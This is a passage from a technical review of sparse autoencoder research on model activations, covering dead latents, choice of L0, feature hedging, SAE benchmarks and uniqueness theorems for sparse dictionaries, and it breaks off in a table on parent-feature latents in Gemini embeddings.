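The remedy is to start the offset at the centre of the data. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the end of training from about 75% to almost none. The extra live latents were also useful. A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary one with 8,192 captured 73.

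The arithmetic mean is a risky choice of centre because a few very large activation vectors can pull it away from the rest. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 92% with centring on the mean, and none with centring on the geometric median.

Centring the activations doesn't always prevent dead latents. In the genomic model Evo1, just 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so nearly all the latents that fire are aligned with those few directions. About 58% of the latents were still dead after centring and training. Rescaling the components to equal variance before training eliminated the dead latents that remained at initialisation after centring.

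Outliers probably explain few of the dead latents in large dictionaries trained on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, though these SAEs had only 8,192 latents. Gao and colleagues initialized the offset to the geometric median, but up to 90% of their latents still died when they took no other precautions. Their dictionary had 2 million latents, of which only 32 could fire on each input, so extreme width and sparsity are more likely causes.

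### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. A resampled latent is then trained like any other and may die again.

Resampling a dead latent can also cause instability if its learned threshold isn't reset. Wieciech and colleagues traced a collapse in reconstruction at one site in the language model SmolLM3-3B to resampled latents that kept their old thresholds. Every run that also reset the thresholds avoided the collapse during the recorded period, and every run that didn't became at least partly unstable. They consider the problem specific to that site, which had the widest range of activation sizes.

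The auxiliary loss gives dead latents a gradient throughout training. Gao and colleagues take the leftover error e = x − x̂ and reconstruct it from the 512 dead latents with the highest scores on that input. If ê is this second reconstruction, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The dead latents don't contribute to x̂, but they learn directions that the live ones miss, which should help them to win places later. The extra term adds only about 10% to the cost of training, because the encoder has already computed the scores.

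*Explanations that Transfer* gives a recent comparison for dictionaries of 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings. At k = 64, the loss reduced the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38, although the 95% interval around 38 is ±116 with three runs. Without the loss, raising k from 64 to 256 also reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 4%.

Dead latents remain a problem in very sparse dictionaries. MacMillan and Ouellette used the same loss, but their sparser SAEs took much longer to revive latents, and some never reached 90% alive. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents became more common when L0 fell to 15, especially in Matryoshka SAEs.

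When the auxiliary loss applies a ReLU to the dead latents' scores, as in Simon and colleagues' tests, it gives no gradient to latents with negative scores. It still helped at moderate γ by preventing some deaths. As the winners' activations fall and open places for others, some latents' scores can drop below zero, and the loss keeps many of them from doing so. At γ of 30 or more, most of the latents with negative scores had had them from the start, so the loss had fewer deaths to prevent.

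### The pre-activation loss and better starting weights

Anthropic's January 2025 JumpReLU method uses a pre-activation loss, which can provide a gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. On each input, the loss penalizes a latent that does not fire in proportion to the gap between its pre-activation and its threshold. The gradient on the latent's bias is therefore the same whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. An older method, ghost gradients, scales the gradient by the exponential of the pre-activation. At a pre-activation of −10, that factor is about 0.00005, which may be why Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients did little for latents that outliers kept from firing.

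The drawback of the pre-activation loss is that it does not depend on the reconstruction error. It raises a latent's pre-activation until the latent fires, whether or not its direction is useful, and training on the reconstruction error then has to improve the direction. The coefficient has to be small, or the loss would also raise pre-activations on inputs where the latents should not fire.

Better starting weights can prevent some latents from dying. Gao and colleagues start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, then let the two change separately. When a latent fires, it therefore adds back roughly the direction it detected, so it is more likely to reduce the error from the first step. They attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to this initialization and the auxiliary loss, which together kept the share of dead latents on GPT-4 to 7%. Anthropic's method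 also sets the encoder offsets so that each latent initially fires at a chosen rate.

| Dictionary | Repair | Dead without it | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings, 9,216 latents, k = 64 | Auxiliary loss | 29% | 0.4% |
| Gemini embeddings, 9,216 latents, k = 128 | Auxiliary loss | 14% | 2% |
| ESM3, middle layer | Auxiliary loss | about 75% | about 25% |
| ESM3, middle layer | Centred offset | about 75% | near 0 |

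### When a dead latent is the right answer

Reviving dead latents is worthwhile only if there is something left for them to represent. On the four-armed cross, only 4 of Dorrell's 30 latents fired, and the other 26 had nothing to represent because one latent per ray is already optimal under an L1 penalty. Dorrell's proof relies on the fact that adding any number of dead latents to an optimal dictionary does not change its loss.

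An auxiliary loss could do harm here. The L1 penalty makes each active latent's activation too small by λ/2, so the remaining error points along the same four arms. Dead latents trained to reconstruct that error would become copies of the four latents that already work.

Language-model activations lie on far more rays than any dictionary has latents. So if a dictionary trained on them has many dead latents, training has usually missed a split that would lower the loss, though that split may not matter for the model's computation.

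Description length gives a different standard for when to stop adding latents. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a dictionary of intermediate width had the shortest code, and the number of dead latents began to increase at about the width where the code began to lengthen. The dead latents can't have lengthened the code directly, because a latent that is always zero adds no bits to their count. Both changes may occur when there are no more reusable parts for the dictionary to learn. But they did not test the coincidence systematically, and they warn that it may depend on the dataset.

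A low death rate can also come with lower sparsity. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, Simon and colleagues' centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active per input on average, over ten times the target of 64.

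## How many latents should be active, and which rule does best

Researchers usually compare kinds of SAE by training several of each at different sparsity levels and plotting their reconstruction error against L0. Some plot the rise in the model's prediction loss instead. The points for each kind form a curve, and researchers consider the kind with the lowest curve the best.

The plots from 2024 gave a fairly consistent ranking. Gated and TopK SAEs clearly beat L1, JumpReLU beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK, and BatchTopK beat TopK. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of over 200 SAEs of seven kinds. For dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. At an L0 between 100 and 500, only p-annealing and L1 still lagged.

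JumpReLU may have placed third partly because training was short. Each SAE saw 500 million tokens, but this comparison used the original JumpReLU method, which reportedly needs about 2 billion.

Ranking SAEs this way assumes that lower error at a given L0 means better latents, and that any fairly low L0 is as good as any other.

### When the correct dictionary scores worse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested both assumptions on synthetic data with 50 features in perpendicular directions. Some features were more common than others, and there were positive and negative correlations between them. The true L0 was 11. A BatchTopK SAE with 50 latents recovered every feature when its L0 was also 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

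They then built the correct dictionary by hand, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the SAE trained at 5. The correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE also had lower error at the other L0 values below 11. A training method that found exactly the right features would therefore look worse on the usual plot than one that didn't.

The formula Mencattini and colleagues derived for pure latents helps explain the gap. If every feature had value 1, the correct dictionary's error would be the number of features it leaves out, 11 − 5 = 6. The measured error is lower because the features vary in strength and the SAE drops the weakest. A mixed latent can reduce the error further because it reconstructs parts of several features each time it fires.

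Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Suppose two features are present, each with value 1, but only the first one's latent fires. The reconstruction leaves out the second feature, so the squared error is 1. Tilting the first latent's direction so that it contains a tenth as much of the second feature as of the first cuts this error to 0.80. The same tilt adds an error of 0.01 when the first feature appears alone and 0.02 when both latents fire. The tilt therefore lowers the average error if the second feature is present but left out of the reconstruction on at least a tenth of the inputs where the first latent fires. A smaller tilt lowers the average error even when this happens less often.

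This does not overturn the 2024 ranking, because nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. A better curve could mean more mixing if the true L0 is above the values on those plots, but the problem does not arise if it is below them.

### Feature hedging

This kind of mixing is a form of feature hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) first described in dictionaries with too few latents. The simplest SAE in the paper has one latent for two perpendicular features, each with value 1 when present. The latent mostly represents feature 1, and the question is how much of feature 2 its direction includes.

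We get a good approximation by assuming that the latent fires with value 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. Let q be the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present, and r its probability when feature 1 is absent. Squared error is lowest when the reconstruction contains the average amount of feature 2 in each case, which is q or r. The decoder's offset can supply r on every input, so the latent's direction has to supply the remaining q − r.

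| Relationship between the features | q | r | q − r | Feature 2 in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive, about a quarter as much as feature 1 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

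The measured share for the child is slightly above 0.2 because the encoder also responds to feature 2, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. Allowing for this, the best share is 0.24.

A strong L1 penalty helps only in the positive correlation case, where a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires on inputs with feature 2 alone, which increases the penalty. A child feature never appears without its parent, and a negative component never causes extra firing, so the penalty does not discourage mixing either into the latent.

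A wider dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error, so choosing a width means trading one against the other. Hedging adds the extra feature to both the latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction, whereas absorption changes only the parent latent's encoder and leaves its decoder direction correct.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. They compared this shift with that in a copy of the SAE trained on the same data without extra latents, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2b, hedging fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached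 zero. It was higher in BatchTopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs, which fits the protective effect of the penalty in the table.

The measure may also pick up some ordinary splitting. If a new latent takes over some of a broad latent's inputs, the broad latent's direction will shift toward the average of the inputs that remain.

Too low an L0 has much the same effect as too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the correlated feature. With a correlation of −0.4 they picked up a negative component, and with no correlation they picked up none. The offset probably matters here too, since the proof leaves it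 out and predicts a positive component in all three cases.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

The damage from a low L0 is also hard to undo. On the data with 50 features, an SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11 still had many wrong latents, while one whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. When L0 is too high, many solutions reconstruct the data equally well, and training favors neither the correct one nor a wrong one.

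### Looking for the right L0 in language models

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed to detect mixing without knowing the features. The final version of their paper, published at ICML 2026, uses the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If two otherwise perpendicular latents both contain a share γ of some third feature, their cosine similarity is γ², so mixing raises the average. On the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions.

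They also use decoder projections, the dot products of activation vectors with the decoder directions. A latent that mixes parts of many features will have a sizeable dot product with inputs unrelated to its main feature, which widens the distribution of these products around zero.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. As a separate check on quality, they trained a classifier on a few latents for each of more than 100 labelled concepts. In both models, the classifiers did best at an L0 of around 200. Below that, the similarity between decoder directions rose sharply and the classifiers got worse. Most public SAEs whose L0 they could find were below 100, so if this result is general, many of them contain mixed latents.

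The evidence against a very low L0 is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200 in particular. Llama's similarity curve had a clear minimum, but Gemma's was nearly flat over a long range, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. The L0 that matches the classifier results is at the bend in the curve, just before the sharp rise, and a researcher has to pick out that bend by eye. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one.

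Part of the difficulty is that mixing only slightly raises the average absolute cosine similarity between latents. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2b's activation vectors, have an average of about 0.017. If every latent contained a share of 0.1 of the same extra feature, the average would rise only to about 0.018.

### Why JumpReLU copes better with a high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on another layer of Gemma-2-2b, using Anthropic's training method for JumpReLU. The two behaved similarly at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU's decoder directions stayed less similar to one another than BatchTopK's did, and classifiers trained on JumpReLU's latents did much better.

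This is probably because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. Suppose latent A's pre-activation is 3 when its feature is present and up to 1 from interference alone, while the corresponding values for latent B are 0.8 and 0.3. A shared threshold has to be below 0.8 for B to fire, but then A can also fire on interference. With separate thresholds of 2 for A and 0.5 for B, each latent fires when its feature is present and not on interference alone.

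The decoder projections support this explanation. At an L0 of 750, most of the BatchTopK projections were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new cluster of large positive projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. In JumpReLU SAEs, the thresholds varied more between latents as L0 rose, as expected if they were adapting.

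A BatchTopK encoder can partly reproduce the effect of a separate threshold for each latent by giving each one a different offset, and its offsets did vary more than JumpReLU's. But an offset also lowers strong activations, which is the problem Gated SAEs were designed to solve.

Separate thresholds may be only part of the explanation. Anthropic's method also lets the threshold's gradient reach the encoder weights, whereas BatchTopK's cutoff has no gradient. A JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold, trained the same way, would separate the two effects.

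### A test with 16,384 known features

Fifty perpendicular features do not resemble those of a language model closely. *SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, provides a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees of parents and children, three levels deep below the root, in which at most one of four siblings can be present at a time. Features range from very common to very rare, and the true L0 is 34. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

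The benchmark scores recovery in two ways. The direction score pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity across the pairs. The firing score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction and computes its F1 score.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, with an L0 from 15 to 45 and five runs at each setting:

| Kind of SAE | Reconstruction | Recovery of features |
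|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate, nearly equal | Intermediate, nearly equal |
| Matryoshka (BatchTopK) | Poor | Best, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
| L1 | Poor | Poor in the standard setting |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly tied on both scores and on reconstruction, and their firing scores were almost identical at an L0 of 20 or 25. This suggests that the gaps between them on earlier plots are weak evidence of which learns better latents.

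Matching Pursuit is the clearest example of how good reconstruction can be misleading. It chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit recovered the features less well but reconstructed better, while the other SAEs reconstructed less well. It appears to use the accidental overlaps between directions to fit each vector. Bricken and colleagues were worried about a related problem when they chose a one-pass encoder over an iterative search.

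Matryoshka may have led partly because the data had features that form trees, which suit nested dictionaries. It also had an auxiliary loss designed for it, which improved its scores, especially at low L0. Still, it led on both measures of recovery when the researchers varied the overlap between features, the strength of their correlations and the depth of the trees.

Even the best SAE, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of only about 0.88 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with 0.974 for linear classifiers trained with the correct labels. The activation vectors therefore contain the information in a linearly readable form, but the SAEs don't fully recover it without labels. Curved or otherwise nonlinear features can't explain this gap, because every feature in this data is a direction, though they may add to the problem in language models.

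L1 does best on directions in one setting, where feature strengths vary widely. Normally, a feature's strength varies little around an average of 4 to 5. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation to as much as 10, direction scores improved for every SAE, and L1 had the best score at the high end. They don't know why. It may be because widely varying strengths are closer to the Laplace prior behind the L1 penalty, in which many values are weak and a few are strong.

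Firing scores fell for every SAE in the same tests. Weak activations are hard to tell from interference, but the benchmark itself seems to cause some of the fall. It sets negative strengths to zero, so at a standard deviation of 10, about a third of a feature's appearances have a strength of zero. The benchmark's written definition still counts these as appearances, although no encoder could detect them.

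### What the language-model benchmarks add

SAEBench scores SAEs on eight measures, and the resulting rankings often differ from the ranking by reconstruction. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight, although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed better. P-annealing had less absorption than Gated SAEs but worse reconstruction. L1 SAEs were behind on most measures but were best at representing a labelled concept with a single latent at an L0 above 200.

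The best L0 also depended on the measure. Automated explanations of latents tended to be more accurate at low L0, while reconstruction and absorption improved as L0 rose. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, below the value of about 200 from the classifier tests. The two recommendations needn't conflict, because a compromise between several uses can differ from the number of features present.

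Some of these scores are less reliable than they look. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
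| Classifier on 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classifier on 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two measures involve deleting latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether deleting the gender latents corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fall as an SAE trains, which, taken at face value, would mean training makes SAEs worse. On SynthSAEBench data, the perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

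Chanin advises against using either measure. This weakens the case for Matryoshka somewhat, because two of its five wins are on these measures. The other three are on a single-latent classifier test, absorption, and RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Together with the synthetic results, these three wins still favor Matryoshka over plain BatchTopK, at least for separating concepts.

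Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three training runs of each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three runs. A researcher who tests a new activation rule with one run per setting could easily report an improvement that another run would reverse.

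Reconstruction error is thus the most precise measure available, which helps explain why researchers keep using it. But that precision doesn't help if mixed latents give lower error than unmixed ones.

Chanin is an author of all the studies discussed here, including SAEBench, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Others can at least check the synthetic results easily, because the code is public and an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one processor.

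### What a correct L0 means for a narrow dictionary

On the data with 50 features, the correct L0 is the average number of features present, which is 11, but only if the dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 25 latents on this data and reasoned that they should represent the 25 most common features. On average, 7.6 of those are present, so the target L0 should be 7.6. The latents were purest and their decoder directions least similar near that value. However, the latents still contained parts of the 25 missing features, because a correct L0 does not remove the hedging caused by having too few latents.

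More generally, if a dictionary has m latents and represents features with frequencies p₁, …, pₘ, its correct L0 is

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

The right L0 depends on the dictionary's width as well as on the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the i-th most common feature is present on a share 20/(i + 40) of inputs. The right L0 is then the sum of these shares over the features in the dictionary, which is about 134 for the 32,768 most common features and about 203 for the 1,048,576 most common. The sum grows without limit as the dictionary gets wider, so no single L0 is right for this imaginary model at every width. Likewise, the value of about 200 for Gemma-2-2b applies to dictionaries with 32,768 latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect narrower ones to need a lower L0.

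The sum also assumes that each latent fires whenever its feature is present. In the absorption experiment with 12 synthetic features, the absorbed dictionary needed fewer active latents than the faithful one. Both reconstruct the data, so the number of active latents needed depends on which dictionary we want.

L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so it can be correct even when the individual rates, which are what matter, are wrong. Suppose two features are present on 10% and 2% of inputs, but their latents each fire on 6%. Their combined L0 is 0.12, the correct value, but the first latent misses at least two-fifths of its feature's appearances, and at least two-thirds of the second latent's firings are false positives.

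The best L0 may also depend on whether latents are judged by their directions or by when they fire. In Chanin's tests on SynthSAEBench data, firing scores for most kinds of SAE peaked at a particular L0 and then declined, while direction scores stayed high as L0 rose further. The performance of classifiers trained on a few latents tracked direction scores more closely than firing scores, because a classifier can set its own cutoff for each latent and so compensate for one that fires too often. The peak near 200 in language models may therefore be higher than the L0 at which latents fire on the right inputs.

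Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 during a single training run, starting high and lowering it for as long as the similarity between decoder directions kept falling. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. There, the similarity changes slowly near its minimum and responds to a new L0 only after many training steps, so the search easily overshoots.

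## When a sparse dictionary is unique, and what that predicts

Splitting, absorption and hedging occur because, under particular conditions, another dictionary scores better than the features themselves. Sparsity works best when every activation vector is an exact sum of a few features and the features occur in all combinations. In that case, could a different dictionary describe the activation vectors equally well?

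### Classical uniqueness results

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that a sparse dictionary is unique under fairly mild conditions. Suppose each data vector is a weighted sum of at most k out of m fixed directions, and no two different sums of this kind give the same vector. Then, with enough suitable data, any other dictionary of m directions that rebuilds every vector from at most k of them must be the same apart from the order and scale of its entries. Earlier work had required that different sums in the other dictionary also give different vectors, but Hillar and Sommer did not need this requirement.

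When k = 1, every data vector lies on one of m lines, so another dictionary with m entries must have an entry along each line. When k = 2, vectors that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and the other dictionary must use two entries to cover it. Vectors that combine features 1 and 3 fill a second plane, which meets the first along the line of feature 1, so the other dictionary must also have an entry along that line.

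The condition on the directions is easy to meet. Random directions in n dimensions almost always satisfy it if n is at least 2k, so 2,304 dimensions would allow more than 1,000 features to be present at once. The data requirement is harder to meet. One version of the proof uses k + 1 random vectors for each possible set of k features. That is 135 vectors for 10 features taken two at a time, but more than 10¹¹⁰ for 32,768 features taken 32 at a time. Much less data may be enough in practice. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that on the order of n log n vectors are enough for randomly generated sparse data, but only when there are as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

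*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the uniqueness result to noisy data. Hillar and Sommer also describe an example in which sparse coding on randomly compressed patches of photographs gave a dictionary that looked like noise. Comparing its codes with the original patches revealed the same edge-like entries that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images.

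These results compare dictionaries with the same width and the same limit on active entries. For a language model, nobody knows the right value of either.

### A postulate about language models

Peng and colleagues let both numbers vary. Their theory of atomic features, from October 2026, starts from an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis:

x = z₁a₁ + … + z_M a_M

Here M is the number of features. The values z are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero on any input. The directions have length 1 and must satisfy a restricted isometry condition. For some fixed γ above zero, every list of values v with at most 2K nonzero entries has to satisfy

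‖v₁a₁ + … + v_M a_M‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

Two codes with K active features differ in at most 2K places, so the condition means that codes a distance of 1 apart give activation vectors at least γ apart. A small error in the vector therefore cannot correspond to a large difference in the features. The three directions at 120° satisfy the condition for K = 1, with γ = 0.71, but they fail it for K = 2 because they sum to zero.

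The condition makes it possible to calculate the feature values from the activation vector, but the calculation may be complicated. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish between representing features linearly and being able to read them back with a linear calculation. A layer can do the first without allowing the second, and an SAE's encoder is little more than a linear calculation with a cutoff. They prove that even when features are both represented linearly and linearly readable, their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

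The postulate is also a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which the circles found for days and months seem to contradict. Peng and colleagues reply that a circle can result from features that are active on some of the same inputs. They recovered the calendar's curved structure using only the values of 12 month-related latents from one of their SAEs. They chose those latents by inspection, so the result shows that the postulate is compatible with a circle but doesn't establish that the model builds one this way.

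### What a smaller dictionary costs

The uniqueness theorem also has a richness condition. Every set of K features must occur in the inputs, and no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can cover the values each set takes. For K = 2, this rules out a pair whose values all lie on a few lines, as they would if one feature were always twice as strong as the other. A child feature that never appears without its parent also violates the condition, because sets containing the child but not the parent never occur. Any finite dataset violates it when K is 2 or more, because a finite number of lines can pass through all its points. The theorem therefore assumes an idealised, unlimited supply of inputs.

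Suppose another dictionary, which also satisfies restricted isometry, reconstructs every activation vector exactly with M′ latents and at most K′ active. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- K′ cannot be less than K, however wide the dictionary is.
- If M′ = M and K′ = K, the dictionary is the original one in a different order.
- If M′ is less than M, K′ is at least 2K.

(They call K the "description length", but it is a number of latents and not of bits.)

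A simple case with K = 1 shows where the doubling comes from. Three features lie in a plane at 0°, 45° and 90°, and one is present on each input. Two latents, at 0° and 90°, can reconstruct all three features, but the feature at 45° needs both latents instead of one.

For larger K, the proof links each feature to the latents that reconstruct it. If K′ is less than 2K, any K features use fewer than 2K latents in total, because a single set of active latents has to cover all their combinations. Restricted isometry implies that any group of up to 2K features uses at least as many latents as it has features. Peng and colleagues show from these two facts that each feature can be matched to a different latent, so the dictionary must have at least M latents. They also provide versions of the proofs for the proof checker Lean.

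The theorem concerns the worst input. In the example, if the feature at 45° is present on only 1% of inputs, removing its latent raises the average L0 from 1 to 1.01, so a training objective based on average L0 would barely change. The theorem also permits dictionaries wider than M with K′ = K, so it doesn't rule out an extra latent for a common combination.

If the feature directions are random, the cost of a smaller dictionary can be far higher. For almost every choice of directions in n dimensions,

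K′ ≥ 1 + (n − 1)(M − M′)/M

as long as M′ is greater than n. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer latents than features would need at least 309 active latents on some input, however small K is. A trained network's directions are unlikely to be random, though.

### Recovery when the dictionary is too narrow

An SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has features, and it never reconstructs activations exactly. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

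pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery here means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and fires on nearly the same inputs.

Assigning the m places to the m most common features gives an error at most proportional to T(m). A trained SAE whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible therefore cannot reconstruct a much more common feature badly, because that alone would make its error too large. The rest of the proof resembles the argument about planes, with approximate matches instead of exact ones.

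The theorem also assumes that every input contains exactly K features, with strengths that vary over a continuous range, and that the SAE allows K active latents. For any two features, each must appear without the other at least a fixed fraction of the time, which rules out hierarchies.

If frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, so that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. The condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C), so quadrupling the width m doubles the number of features guaranteed to be recovered. The constant C in the proof is above 10¹⁹ even when K is 2, so taken literally, the theorem guarantees nothing at a width of 4,096. With C = 1, it would guarantee recovery of roughly 64 features. The theorem is better evidence about how recovery should grow with width than about how many features a given SAE recovers.

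In simulations, Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, with eight features active on each input, and trained TopK SAEs of various widths. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than expected from the theorem's rate. With k = 8 and an exponent of 1.6, about 95% of the latents in each narrower SAE had a match in every wider one, judged by their activations. When k was much too small, this agreement in activations fell sharply, even when many directions still matched.

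A second version of the theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child accompanies the parent. If the family is common enough, the SAE has one latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child. It need not recover the children's directions. For a parent with direction a and value p, and a child with direction b and value q,

pa + qb = (p + tq)a + q(b − ta)

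for any t. If t is positive, both latents still fire on the same inputs as before, but the child's latent has a different direction.

### Three tests on embedding models

The theory makes three predictions that we can test without knowing the features. Many latents in a narrow SAE should have matches in all wider ones, SAEs trained on different data should share latents, and wide enough SAEs should have latents for both parent and child features.

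Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the width grew. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one match in the other SAE.

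| Width and k | Gemini: matched in every wider SAE | Nemotron: matched in every wider SAE | Gemini: matched after retraining at the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096, k = 32 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768, k = 64 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

For comparison, the last column shows how many latents match when only the random seed changes. At a width of 32,768, going to wider Gemini SAEs loses only slightly more latents than retraining with a new seed. So width destabilises latents less than the usual account of splitting suggests, but almost half of the latents at this width depend on the seed. The theory attributes this to rarer features, whose recovery it doesn't guarantee. Consistent with this, in SAEs with 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen latent that persisted was more common than one that didn't in 80–92% of comparisons.

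A threshold of 0.7 is lenient, however. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so it counts as a match for a latent that represents only one. Direction also doesn't determine whether latents fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that latents from two SAEs can have the same direction and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct the data exactly.

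Judged by activation correlation, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted from a width of 4,096. This test can also miss a split. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, a narrow latent that receives half of a broad latent's squared activation has a similarity of 0.71 to it. For latents that rarely fire, their similarity measure is nearly the same as correlation. The results are therefore good evidence against repeated splitting of most latents, but not against a single split into two.

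For the second test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of the data. Two of the selections had no datasets in common, and only one of those two used Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match in another SAE. For directions from principal component analysis (PCA), the share was usually about 1% and never more than 15%. This comparison somewhat favors the SAEs, because low agreement is expected from PCA when several components have nearly equal variance. A small change in the data can then rotate those components freely. The agreement between the SAEs is therefore more informative than the gap between SAEs and PCA.

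Latents also matched across the two models, though less often. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the widest SAEs had a correlation of at least 0.7 with a latent in the other model.

### Parents that disappear and return

The third test used categories with known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of English words, the continents and countries of cities, and the classification of species. For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the latent and threshold that best detected it on half of the examples, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. No SAE detected continents reliably until the text included the question "what continent is [city] in".

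Some parents followed a U-shaped path. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for words beginning with "a" fires on four groups of those words:

| Width and k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
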